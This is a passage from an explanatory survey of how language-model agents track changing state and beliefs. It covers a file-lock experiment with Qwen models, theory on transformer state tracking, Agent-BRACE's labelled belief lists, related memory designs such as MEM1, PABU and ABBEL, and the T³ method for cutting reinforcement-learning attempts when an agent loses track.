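Retained reasoning can also act as an example for the model to follow. When Qwen3-8B ran in a plain-text format instead of its usual chat format, it mostly stopped reasoning if its history contained only commands, writing fewer than 20 characters on 87% of turns. When the history included its earlier reasoning, it kept reasoning, and violations fell from 17.7% to 7.6%. In that format, the comparison no longer separates the effect of retaining earlier reasoning from the effect of generating new reasoning.

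Failure to keep up with the toggles explains only a small part of the 22.8%. Of the 112 violations at log files, 106 involved a file that was last stated to be "locked" and had not been toggled since. On a set of saved histories, the same model answered questions about such unchanged locks almost perfectly without reasoning. Much of the benefit therefore came from connecting a known lock to the rule against touching locked files, rather than from tracking.

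### When a note goes out of date

To test tracking directly, Mouseli and Moayedi looked for points where the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked. They then compared two continuations of the same history. In one nothing changed, and in the other a toggle locked the file. Qwen3-8B moved the file this often, out of 75 cases:

| Condition | No toggle (the move is allowed) | Toggle locks the file (the move breaks the rule) |
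|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, notes removed | 10 | 10 |
| No reasoning, notes kept | 36 | 31 |
| Reasoning, notes removed | 36 | 19 |
| Reasoning, notes kept | 52 | 21 |

Without current reasoning, the stale note raised unsafe moves from 10 to 31. The note made the agent much more willing to move the file (left-hand column), which was right while the note was true, but the agent barely reacted to the toggle. The agent without notes did not react either, and it was safer only because it seldom moved the file.

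Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning made 17 unsafe moves with the note and 20 without it, so only one of the two models shows harm from stale notes. With both reasoning and notes, Qwen3.5-9B made one unsafe move, and in 36 cases it checked the file first.

A second set of 75 cases per model reversed the test, with a note that the file was locked and a toggle that unlocked it. Mouseli and Moayedi combined both sets into one score, the average change in whether the agent moves the file. A change counts as positive when it matches the new lock state, and the maximum score is 1. With notes kept, current reasoning raised the score from 0.07 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.11 to 0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B. Both models clearly improved, but their scores are still far from showing reliable updating.

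Qwen3-8B's remaining 21 errors have something in common. In every one, the job had already toggled the same file earlier in the episode. In eleven, the model even wrote that the file had been toggled "again" and still concluded that it was unlocked. Mouseli and Moayedi then labeled each announcement with the command it followed and added a sentence saying that each one was a separate event. In a fresh run, this cut the unsafe moves from 26 to 13. The labels had no clear effect when the model did not reason. The model seems to have trouble telling repeated events apart, and a designer can partly fix this in the observations, without touching the weights. (An agent can carry a stale assumption from one task to the next as well.)

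### Whether the action follows the reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether reasoning helps only because it gives a model more computation before it acts. They took 400 saved histories for each model and changed only the text just before the command. With no text there, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempts were violations, compared with 6% when it had its own reasoning. The rate was 47% with a row of dots as long as that reasoning, and 82% with reasoning the model had written for a different history. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate was 40% with no text, 4% with its own reasoning, and 40% with either the dots or reasoning from a different history.

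In the most surprising control, the models received an accurate table of every file's lock and location, but this lowered the violation rate per attempt only to 32% for Qwen3-8B and 16% for Qwen3.5-9B. The models also acted less cautiously with the table. Qwen3-8B used "stat" 18 times instead of 155 and made 101 attempts instead of 43, so its total number of violations rose from 21 to 32. It often moved a file that the table listed as locked. Putting the correct state in the prompt is therefore not enough to ensure a good action, at least for a model of this size that has to answer at once.

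Swapping the reasoning between histories gives the best evidence that the model's action depends on what its reasoning says. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, and let the model reason about each. Then they put the reasoning for the unlocked version into the locked history. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, almost as often as it moved the file when it was unlocked (45). With the reasoning it wrote for the locked history, it never moved the locked file. When the reasoning was kept the same, changing the history affected whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs.

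For Qwen3-8B this also held when a toggle had reversed the opening value. Qwen3.5-9B, however, became more cautious in these cases without getting better at moving a file that the toggle had unlocked. Its own reasoning cut moves of the locked file from 98 to 7 out of 303, while moves of the unlocked file went from 13 to 12.

The action seems to follow the plan in the reasoning more than the individual facts stated there. When Mouseli and Moayedi reversed only the explicit statements about a file's lock, the decision to move the file changed in just one pair. One edited text listed alpha.log as unlocked but still concluded "unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left the file alone. These tests show that the written reasoning has a strong causal effect on the next command, but they don't show how the model arrived at that reasoning or that the text reports everything that influenced it.

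Mouseli and Moayedi also tested whether the model used the information that a probe could read from it. This check was missing for recurrent networks, where a belief can be readable in the hidden state without affecting the action. The probe, trained on Qwen3-8B's internal activations, was almost perfectly accurate at telling whether a file was locked. But when they overwrote the activations along the direction that the probe used, the model's answer about the lock moved at most 2% of the way from "unlocked" to "locked". The probe had found information about the lock, but not in the form the model was using.

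### What a transformer can track

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces each token. This makes state tracking awkward, because the state after each event depends on the state before it. If every layer applied one event, a model with 30 layers could follow only 30 events.

Trained models can do better than that. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow three or five objects through 100 rearrangements. The models combined neighboring rearrangements into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on, so seven rounds were enough for 128 of them. Some models also used a shortcut that first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. The researchers found no evidence that the models simulated the rearrangements one by one. The models were accurate up to about the length they had trained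 on; beyond that, accuracy dropped steeply.

Longer histories still need more rounds, and theory suggests that no fixed number of layers is enough for every length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a fixed-depth circuit can solve by counting and comparing. Following five objects through any number of swaps, as in a shell game, is outside this class if a standard conjecture (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹) is true.

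Written reasoning removes this limit. The model can write down the state after one event, read it back and apply the next, so this text works like the memory of a recurrent network. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a model can simulate any finite-state machine if its number of intermediate tokens grows in proportion to the length of the input. A logarithmic number, such as 10 tokens for an input of 1,000, adds little.

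The file locks are easier than the shell game. Each lock depends only on whether a count is odd or even, so it is a case of parity, which is in TC⁰. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) cites an explicit two-layer transformer that computes parity, but training rarely finds such a solution. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers on parity with inputs of only 8 bits and a large training set, and the transformers reached between 50% and 59% accuracy even on the training data. According to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), this happens because flipping any single bit flips the answer, and a transformer that fits such a function sits in a very steep minimum, where small changes to the weights ruin the result.

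Writing the steps out helps here too. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on parity with inputs of up to 500 bits. Models that wrote the running parity succeeded, even if they wrote it only at every second or third bit. Writing rows of dots instead helped much less, which agrees with the filler test on the Qwen models. They also prove that, for a simplified transformer in which each attention head looks at one position, the number of written steps must grow in proportion to the input's length.

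But none of this directly explains errors after three or seven toggles. The impossibility results concern inputs of arbitrary length, and even a small model could in principle handle such short cases. Qwen3-8B seems to have taken a shortcut and repeated the last value it had read. Mouseli and Moayedi asked it about files that the job had toggled an odd number of times, and measured how often it gave a locked file a higher "locked" score than an unlocked one. Guessing would give 50%. Without reasoning, the model scored 28%, so it systematically favored the outdated value. With its own reasoning, it scored 77%.

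Qwen3.5-9B scored 56% with or without reasoning. Many of its layers are linear recurrent layers, which update a memory by multiplying it by an input-dependent factor. If such a memory stores a lock as +1 or −1, each toggle has to multiply it by −1. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) prove in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that linear recurrent networks of finite precision cannot solve parity if all these multipliers are positive. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed negative multipliers in *Olmo Hybrid*, their own mix of recurrent and attention layers, and note that Qwen 3.5 does not. This restriction fits the weak score but doesn't establish the cause, since Qwen3.5-9B also has ordinary attention layers and its training differs.

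### Why other agents gain more from old reasoning

Keeping earlier reasoning has helped on some other tasks but not all. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that it improved Qwen3-8B's results by about 3–5% on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports particularly large gains in long search and software tasks. In open-ended conversations, however, *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) found that keeping reasoning lowered three of four measures of success.

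*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile most of these results. In an office task, deleting all earlier reasoning lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.67, but keeping only the latest reasoning kept it at 0.87. In another test, once the agent had written its code to disk, deleting the reasoning did not change the score. On this account, old reasoning is valuable when it holds part of the state that exists nowhere else. The file-lock prompt always contains every event, so old reasoning can add little. In the ARC-AGI-3 test of Astra's notes, by contrast, the model lost anything it did not write down.

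However, a complete history is not always a safe substitute. In a 100-turn state-tracking task, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns when the full history stayed in the prompt, while a verified summary of the state preserved accuracy. This looks like the opposite of Mouseli and Moayedi's result with the accurate table. The results probably differ because a tracking task requires only reporting the state, while the file-lock agent also has to decide what the state permits.

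Reasoning also doesn't guarantee correct tracking over long histories. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on documents describing 1,000 room swaps. Using reasoning alone, three models solved all five documents and five solved at most one.

The experiment used two small models from one developer and a world of four files, so it cannot establish how much retention matters for a frontier model working on a large code base. Mouseli and Moayedi also ran other sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and reasoning reduced violations at every size. The reduction was 20.5 points at 8 billion parameters but 11.5 at 14 billion, because the larger model made fewer errors without reasoning. It is unknown whether the gap would close in much larger models. The comparison also doesn't hold computation fixed, since an agent that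 reasons generates far more tokens than one that answers directly.

The study tests the two models without training them further, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning would teach them to track the locks without writing, to revise a stale note, or to act correctly on an accurate table. It also doesn't test whether training a model to write out explicit beliefs would work better than leaving the form of its reasoning open.

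## Agent-BRACE in text adventures: beliefs written out and trained

In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a language agent to write down what it believes about the world and how sure it is, then act on that written belief without seeing the earlier history. The models in the file-lock experiment were not trained to reason in a particular form. The researchers tested the agent in text adventures, where it reads a description of a room, types a command such as "open drawer" and reads what happened.

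### A list of claims and a policy that reads it

Agent-BRACE consists of two language models that start from the same base model. At each turn, the belief model reads the goal, its previous list of claims and the new observation, and writes a new list. The policy model reads the goal, the new list and the same observation, and chooses an action. Nothing else carries over from turn to turn, so the input stays about the same length however long the game lasts.

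Each claim covers one fact and has one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. "Confirmed" is for something the agent has just observed, "almost certain" for something it observed earlier that nothing has since contradicted, and "unknown" for something it has no evidence about. The instructions require claims about the agent's location, possessions and progress, the exits, and the objects that matter for the goal. They forbid plans, which are left to the policy.

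Suppose an agent looking for a key walks from a hall into a study with a desk, a closed cabinet and another door to the north. Over three turns, its list might develop like this:

| Claim | On entering the study | After finding the drawer empty | After opening the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is in the study | confirmed | confirmed | confirmed |
| The south door leads to the hall | almost certain | almost certain | almost certain |
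| The key is in the desk drawer | possible | doubtful | doubtful |
| The key is in the cabinet | possible | probable | confirmed |
| What is behind the north door | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| *Action the policy chooses* | *open the drawer* | *open the cabinet* | *take the key* |

"Take the key" becomes an available action only at the third turn, and the list contains what the policy needs to see that.

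Such a list is much smaller than an exact belief. A house with thirty yes-or-no facts needs only about thirty claims. But the list drops the connections between facts. Suppose the key has a 40% chance of being in the drawer, 40% of being in the cabinet and 20% of being somewhere else. If the drawer turns out to be empty, Bayes' rule raises the cabinet's probability to 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 67%. Agent-BRACE has no formula for this update, and its labels don't have to add up to anything, so the belief model has to learn that an empty drawer makes the cabinet more likely.

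### Two rewards, one of them in five parts

The policy gets a reward of 1 for completing the game and 0 otherwise, and PPO with a learned value network turns this into advantages. The belief model gets a separate reward for every list it writes, based on five scores:

- Tracking: a judge model compares the old list, the observation and the new list. The score is the share of new facts that the new list includes, multiplied by the share of its claims that are not out of date.
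- Correctness: the judge checks each claim against the true state of the game. A true claim earns 1 with a suitable label and 0.5 with a badly chosen one, a false claim earns 0, and the score is the average over the claims it can check.
- Diversity: a program measures how evenly the list uses the seven labels.
- Success: every list from a completed game earns credit, discounted by time step.
- Format: a list that breaks the required structure gets 0.

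The total is format × (tracking + correctness + diversity + success) ÷ 4. For example, the belief model might record that the drawer is open but not that it is empty, and so leave "the key is in the desk drawer" at "possible". It has recorded one of two new facts, and four of its five claims are up to date, so its tracking score is 1/2 × 4/5 = 0.4.

Only tracking and correctness need the judge, a model with 30 billion parameters, and only correctness needs the true state. The trained agent needs neither. During training, the belief model gets feedback on every turn, which makes credit assignment easier for one of the two models but depends on a simulator that can reveal the hidden state.

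Two of the scores can also penalize honest uncertainty. The judge is instructed to count a false claim as incorrect whatever its label, so if the key is in the cabinet, "the key is possibly in the drawer" is penalized as much as "the key is definitely in the drawer". An agent that sensibly lists both places will lose credit for one of them. The diversity score has the opposite fault because it rewards a spread of labels even when the agent can see everything in the room and should label every claim "confirmed".

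Before reinforcement learning, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the belief model on lists written by a larger model, GPT-5.4 mini. They argue that this taught it little beyond the format. The format score was about 0.98 from the start of reinforcement learning, while correctness began near 0.2 and rose to 0.65.

### Results on three kinds of game

All the games came from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures. In Quest, the agent has to find and use objects in the right order. In Treasure, it searches a maze for a named object, and in Cooking it finds a recipe, collects the ingredients and prepares the meal. Agent-BRACE trained only on Quest, in worlds of two to four rooms with at most 15 turns per game. The tests used 200 new games of each kind, with up to 100 turns per game and six to eight rooms in the Quest games.

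The main baseline is a single model that reads the full history and outputs an action directly. It also trained on Quest with PPO and the same success reward. The table shows the percentage of games each agent completed:

| Agent | Quest | Treasure | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model, RL without explicit beliefs | 56.0 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| 3B model, Agent-BRACE | 78.5 | 81.5 | 58.5 | 72.8 |
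| 4B model, no training | 61.5 | 65.0 | 69.5 | 65.3 |
| 4B model, RL without explicit beliefs | 74.0 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| 4B model, Agent-BRACE | 88.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 79.3 |

The gain is 14.5 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 5.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter one. On Cooking, the 4B version did worse than the baseline and no better than the same model without any training. It also took more steps, 44.6 on average against 31.9. Singh and colleagues describe Cooking as a game that requires fine-grained tracking of uncertainty, which is where a method that trains beliefs should help. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the 4B version completed 30.7% of tasks and the baseline 27.9%.

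### How well the labels match the truth

An agent's beliefs are well calibrated if, for example, the claims it considers 75% likely are true about 75% of the time. Singh and colleagues measured this with the Brier score. They gave each label a probability, such as 1 for "confirmed", 0.75 for "probable", 0.5 for "possible" and 0 for "unknown". The score is the average squared difference between that probability and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if true and 0 if false. For a "probable" claim, the squared difference is about 0.06 if the claim is true and 0.56 if it is false. A perfect score is 0, and giving every claim a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25.

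Within an episode, the 4B version's score on Quest improved from 0.40 at the first step to 0.28 by step 14 (lower is better). Both figures are above 0.25, although the paper's text describes them as below it.

The improvement also seems to come entirely from the growing share of confirmed claims, which rose from 21% to 52%. At least 95% of confirmed claims were true, so they averaged 0.05 or less. Since the overall score was 0.40 at the start and 0.28 at the end, the remaining claims must have averaged about 0.50 at the start and at least 0.53 at the end. The agent had seen more of its world but, by this measure, had not become better at judging the claims it hadn't confirmed.

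This is partly an effect of the measure, which scores "unknown" as a firm prediction that the claim is false, although the instructions define it as having no evidence. Of the claims labeled "unknown", 68% were true in the first five steps and 54% in steps 10 to 15. Each true claim labeled "unknown" receives a penalty of 1, which would be 0.25 if "unknown" were scored as 0.5. It is also unclear what would make a claim like "whether the shelf holds anything is unknown" true.

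Even so, the agent seems underconfident. In one example from Singh and colleagues, the agent has just read that a shelf in the pantry is empty, yet in its list of beliefs it labels the shelf's presence "probable" and its contents "unknown". They argue that underconfidence is safer than overconfidence because a hesitant agent keeps gathering evidence. That is reasonable, but gathering evidence also uses up turns.

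### Keeping one best guess or a running summary

Several other systems also replace the history with something shorter, as compaction does in long sessions. In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to rewrite one "internal state" at every turn. This text mixes facts worth keeping with reasoning about what to do next. They trained the model with PPO and rewarded only success on the task, so the text itself isn't checked. The software deletes the earlier turns, including the original observations, so the model can't go back to look up a fact it copied wrongly or left out.

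This worked well for answering questions with a search tool. After training on pairs of questions, a 7B version of MEM1 handled 16 at a time and did 3.5 times as well as an untrained 14B model while using 3.7 times less memory. An answer stays true once found, so a summary loses little by recording it as settled. In the TextWorld games, where doors open and objects move, Singh and colleagues found that MEM1 averaged only 37.3% (3B) and 45.0% (4B). They attribute this to lost information, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a trained agent that kept its full history and reasoned before each action scored only 13.0% on Cooking, compared with 10.0% for the 4B version of MEM1.

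PABU, by Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), keeps a more selective record. The record contains the task, a short description of the current stage (such as "find the milk"), the actions already tried in that stage, the actions now available and a few saved observations. After each turn, the model decides whether to save or discard the latest observation. The record includes no measure of uncertainty, and the paper describes the belief state as "not a probabilistic estimate". Its list of available actions is unusual. When Jiang and colleagues removed the list, performance fell most in environments where the possible actions keep changing.

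PABU learns from successful examples by supervised training, without reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues used a 1B model on ALFWorld to separate the effect of better examples from that of PABU's shorter record. With the full history and the original actions, the model completed 48.5% of tasks. Replacing unhelpful actions in the training examples with ones that advanced the task raised this to 84.5%. Switching from the full history to PABU's record then raised it to 90.0% and halved the input. Most of the gain therefore came from better examples, so it is risky to credit a belief format with the whole improvement of the system that uses it.

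ABBEL (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) is the design closest to Agent-BRACE. It calls one model twice per turn, first to update a written belief and then to choose an action from that belief alone. It discards the history and the reasoning behind each update. Existing frontier models often succeeded less when run this way because an early mistake stayed in the belief. In a code-breaking game, for instance, a model wrongly assumed that no character could appear twice. An agent with the full history is more likely to notice such an error and correct its belief.

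Lidayan and colleagues then trained a 7B model with GRPO and added a reward for good beliefs. In a game with a three-character code, a program worked out which characters were still possible in each position and gave the written belief a reward of 1 if it matched exactly and 0 otherwise. It stopped grading after the first wrong belief so that later ones weren't penalized for an inherited mistake. The agent made 10.8 wrong guesses per game without this reward and 9.0 with it, compared with 9.7 for an agent trained on the full history. In a programming task, they graded each belief by how well the model could reconstruct the latest observation from it. This raised the share of fully solved tasks from 31.4% to 35.6%, compared with 39.3% with the full history.

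ABBEL achieved this without any probability labels. A belief such as "The first character is A, C or F" expresses uncertainty, although it doesn't indicate which of the three is most likely. So Singh and colleagues are not quite fair when they say that ABBEL, like PABU, reduces the belief to a single best guess.

The harm from keeping only one guess is clearest when the guess affects what the agent does next. In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an online service that times out several times. An agent that records "the service has failed" will stop using it, and so never discover that it was only busy. Their system stores both explanations with confidence scores, which they say are not calibrated probabilities. On ALFWorld it succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 51.8% when the agent no longer saw the alternatives and their scores.

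### Whether the uncertainty labels produce the gain

Agent-BRACE differs from its baseline in more than its labels. It has a second model, lists written by GPT-5.4 mini, a judge that can see the true state, and a much shorter input. Singh and colleagues removed several of these in turn, with the following average scores:

| Version | 3B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full Agent-BRACE | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3 | 65.3 |
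| No tracking or correctness reward | not reported | 75.3 |
| Belief model rewarded only for success | 71.3 | 60.8 |
| No supervised start, general instructions | not reported | 69.3 |
| Belief model not trained with the policy | 51.3 | 56.7 |
| Untrained summary in place of the list | 39.4 | 45.3 |
| *RL without explicit beliefs* | *58.3* | *74.0* |

The most direct test of the graded labels is the version with only two labels, and its results differ by model size. With the 3B model, this version still beats the baseline by 10 points, so about two-thirds of the gain doesn't depend on graded labels. With the 4B model, it falls almost 9 points below the baseline, which suggests that the grades are essential. One of the two labels is "unknown", so this version can still express uncertainty. It therefore tests whether degrees of uncertainty help, not whether expressing uncertainty helps at all.

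The summary version had neither the labels nor a trained belief model, so the lack of either could explain its poor result, which Singh and colleagues treat as evidence for the labels. A fairer comparison is between the summary and the untrained belief model that still wrote labeled claims, which did 11 to 12 points better at both sizes. Some of that difference could come from the labels and some from breaking the text into separate facts with required topics.

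Extra supervision matters for the 4B model. Without the judge's two rewards, its lead over the baseline shrinks from 5.3 points to 1.3, and a lead that small could easily be chance with 600 test games. Without the supervised start and the game-specific instructions, it drops below the baseline. This weakens the argument that the initial training taught only format, although the test removed both aids at once and so doesn't show how much each contributed. The 3B model kept nearly all of its gain when its belief model was rewarded only for success, so the judge's rewards can't explain that gain.

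The judge's two rewards also seem to have caused the poor result on Cooking. Without them, the 4B version completed 82.0% of the Cooking games, up from 69.0% and better than the baseline's 75.5%, but its scores on Quest and Treasure fell by 16 and 9 points. The rewards may have overfitted the belief model to Quest, the only game it trained on. The penalty for listing possibilities that turn out to be false may also have contributed.

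So the evidence is stronger for the full method than for the labels alone. There is no comparison with an agent that has both models, the supervised start, and the judge, but lists only the most likely value of each fact.

Tests that don't train the model avoid some of these problems. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let unmodified language models query a hand-written program that tracked where an object could be. In one condition, the program reported only what the agent had already seen. In another, it also listed the places where the object might still be, and this consistently worked better. The researchers then made some hiding places much more likely than others. Agents that received the probabilities found objects sooner than agents that received only the list of possible places, but both succeeded about equally often within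 the allowed steps. Most of the benefit thus came from knowing which places were still possible. The program also included information about where the game never puts certain objects, which the agent had no way to observe, so part of the benefit came from this extra information.

Probabilities should matter more when a wrong action carries a large penalty, as in the tiger problem. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) gave GPT-4o that problem in 40 episodes. Whether it kept a belief in ordinary words or kept none, the model opened a door immediately every time and found the prize in 32 episodes. When a program supplied the exact probabilities, the model listened 1.45 times on average and found the prize in 38. The test is small, and in a second run with the exact probabilities the model succeeded in only 21 of 25 episodes. Still, it shows that asking a model to describe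 its uncertainty does not necessarily make it act more carefully.

Agent-BRACE might avoid this problem, because its policy trains on the lists and has no other record of earlier turns. But it is still unclear how the policy uses the labels. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) notes that Agent-BRACE never scores a stated belief against the action that followed it. One could test the labels' effect by changing "possible" to "confirmed" in a trained agent's list and seeing whether the agent stops searching, much as Mouseli and Moayedi swapped the reasoning between file-lock histories.

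Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a 20-billion-parameter model in a small grid with a key and a locked door in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. In three of the failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into it anyway. Over 3,194 decisions, reasoning before each move brought the model's actions closer to those its decoded beliefs supported, even though the beliefs became less precise. So better actions don't always come from better beliefs, and an agent's score alone can't show which of the two has improved.

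## Guessing games and puzzles: how wrong beliefs mislead training

A wrong belief can damage an agent's training as well as its next action. If an agent asks sensible questions, then loses track and fails, the training algorithm may penalize the sensible questions too. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, using games where an agent asks questions to find a hidden answer. Their remedy, T³, stops a training attempt when the agent seems to have lost track. Unlike the file locks, the hidden answer never changes, so the agent only has to rule out possibilities.

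### Counting the candidates

One of the games has a secret four-digit number that uses each of the digits 1 to 4 once, which gives 24 candidates. After each guess, the agent learns how many digits are in the right place. The game makes the first guess itself. If the secret is 4312, an attempt might go like this:

| Guess | Digits in the right place | Candidates left | −log b(s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
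| none yet | | 24 | 3.18 |
| 1234 | 0 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 2143 | 0 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 3412 | 2 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 3421 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Here s* is the true answer and b(s*) is the probability the agent assigns to it. An agent that tracks the replies perfectly considers all remaining candidates equally likely, so b(s*) is 1 divided by the number of remaining candidates. Zou and colleagues measure progress by Ψ = −log b(s*), which reaches zero when the agent is certain of the right answer.

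A language model may not track the replies perfectly. Suppose it fails to account for the second reply and guesses 2413 next. This can't be the secret, because 2143 also began with 2 and had no digit in the right place. The model's beliefs can even become less accurate than they were at the start. If it assigns so much probability to a wrong number that the true one gets only 1%, Ψ is 4.6.

### The belief trap region

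The first theorem describes when an agent stops making progress. Each reply contains information that would lower Ψ if the agent updated its belief perfectly, but the agent's updating error raises Ψ. Zou and colleagues assume that, once Ψ is large enough, this error grows at least in proportion to Ψ. The information in one reply is limited, so beyond some point the error outweighs it and Ψ no longer falls on average. For example, if a reply can lower Ψ by at most 0.7 and the error raises it by 0.2 × Ψ, the agent can expect progress only while Ψ is below 3.5. Zou and colleagues call the set of beliefs from which an agent can expect no further progress a belief trap region.

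The researchers tested the assumption on more than 150,000 updates by Qwen2.5 models in a game about film preferences. The agent has to work out how much a user values each feature of a film, and it states its estimate every turn. The researchers used the squared distance between this estimate and the truth in place of Ψ, and compared each update with an approximate Bayesian one. Among estimates far from the truth, even the 10th percentile of the update errors rose with distance. This makes the assumption plausible for that game.

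The theorem also assumes that every reply has at least some minimum probability, whatever the true answer is. Number guessing breaks this assumption, since a reply has zero probability under every candidate it rules out. "Trap" is also a strong word for what the theorem shows, because a lucky reply can still help an individual attempt recover even if Ψ doesn't fall on average.

### Testing the second theorem

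The second theorem concerns credit assignment with PPO. It assumes that the value estimate V rises with b(s*), which is reasonable because an agent with a more accurate belief is more likely to win. Inside the trap, b(s*) falls by at least ρ per turn on average, and V falls with it. Generalized advantage estimation then adds the resulting negative temporal-difference errors to the advantages of earlier steps.

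Let Δ be the number of turns between an early step and the trap, L the number of turns in the tail after it, and κ the smallest slope of V against b(s*). When γλ is close to 1, the theorem makes the early step's expected advantage negative if

κρ > Δ/L

Zou and colleagues conclude that a long enough tail can reverse the credit for a good early question, but the condition this requires can never hold. A belief lies between 0 and 1, so if it falls by ρ per turn for L turns, ρL is at most 1. The average drop is therefore at most 1/8 per turn over 8 turns, and at most 1/100 over 100. The formal statement in the appendix also uses a fixed drop, and its proof puts V between 0 and 1, so κ is at most 1 too. The condition requires κρL to be greater than Δ, but κρL is at most 1 and Δ is at least 1 for any step before the trap. Smaller values of γλ shrink the tail's contribution further.

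The underlying idea works if we add up the actual changes in V, which gives a condition that attempts can meet. The proof instead allows each early step to raise V by as much as 1, although all of them together can't raise it by more than 1. Suppose γ = λ = 1 and V equals b(s*), the agent's belief in the true state. A good question raises this belief from 0.3 to 0.6, but the agent then gets confused and the belief falls to 0.1 before it answers. If V is right on average at that last step, the question's expected advantage is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. So the credit for early progress turns negative whenever V falls more in the later steps than it rose in the early ones, however many later steps there are.

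Stopping at 0.6 and crediting the question with the value at that point would give the question +0.3. But if the algorithm counts a stopped attempt as a failure with reward 0, the question gets −0.3.

Zou and colleagues also measured advantages directly. In failed attempts, the early tokens had negative advantages on average. Cutting the attempts short made these advantages less negative, and raising the turn limit from 6 to 15 made them more negative. However, the researchers looked only at failures, and their PPO runs used γ = λ = 1. With these settings, the advantage in a failed attempt is 0 − V, which is negative for any positive V, with or without a trap. The measurements therefore support the claim that training penalizes early steps in failed attempts and that cutting reduces this penalty. They don't show that good early questions have negative advantages on average once successful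 attempts are included.

### Cutting an attempt when progress stalls

In principle, T³ stops an attempt when the set of remaining possibilities has hardly shrunk for several turns. Each game needs its own signal for this:

- Number guessing: the agent makes a guess that contradicts an earlier reply.
- Circuit decoding: the agent tests hidden logic circuits to identify them from a list, and three turns pass without ruling out a candidate.
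- Situation puzzles: the agent asks yes-or-no questions to explain a strange story, and the judge replies "unknown" five times in a row.
- Preference estimation and film recommendation: the agent's estimate moves away from the user's true preferences twice in a row.

The last rule uses the true answer during training. Zou and colleagues also tried a rule that doesn't need it, which stops when the agent's estimates have almost stopped changing. On preference estimation, this rule scored between 44.3 and 50.7, depending on the threshold, compared with 49.0 for the original rule and 42.0 without cutting. T³ can therefore work without the true answer.

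The rule for number guessing also stops some useful guesses. The impossible guess 2413 would still have reduced the four remaining candidates to two, just as 3412 did. Sometimes an impossible guess is even the best one. In a three-digit version with the digits 1 to 4, suppose the first guess is 123 and the reply shows that two digits are in the right place and the third is not in the number. The candidates are 124, 143 and 423. The impossible guess 142 gets a different reply for each candidate, so it identifies the number, while a wrong guess from the list leaves two possibilities. An agent trained with T³ can't learn this strategy because the attempt ends before the guess can help.

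Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 200 steps on each game. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except that situation puzzles use word overlap with the true explanation and preference estimation counts estimates close enough to the truth:

| Game | Untrained | PPO | PPO with T³ | GRPO | GRPO with T³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 20.9 | 91.6 | 94.0 | 61.3 | 91.4 |
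| Circuit decoding | 12.5 | 61.7 | 77.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| Situation puzzles | 19.5 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 39.5 |
| Preference estimation | 23.7 | 42.0 | 49.0 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| Film recommendation | 27.7 | 24.3 | 38.0 | 12.0 | 32.7 |

T³ helps in every row, but often most where ordinary training went badly. On number guessing, T³ raises GRPO's score by 30 points, to match PPO without T³. In film recommendation, both algorithms did worse than the untrained model when trained without T³. Zou and colleagues report that without T³, rewards tended to collapse partway through training, and preventing this may account for much of the benefit. Some of the smaller gains, such as 0.7 points with 300 test cases, could be due to chance.

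The second theorem can't explain the large GRPO gain in any case, because GRPO has no value network. A simpler explanation is that cutting keeps the algorithm from reinforcing whatever the agent writes after losing track. Cutting also stops an agent that has contradicted an earlier reply from winning by luck, which in effect penalizes contradictions.

Shortening attempts seems to help even when the stopping point is random. As a control, Zou and colleagues stopped PPO attempts on circuit decoding at random. With a 10% chance of stopping at each step, the score rose from 61.7 to 69.0, almost half of the gain from T³. With a 50% chance it fell to 13.2, as expected when only 3% of attempts would get past five steps. Stopping after two stalled turns scored 69.2, about the same as the 10% random rule, while waiting for three or four stalled turns scored 77.8 and 79.3. So the timing of the stop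 also matters, and the rule should not stop attempts too soon.

### Asking better questions and using the replies
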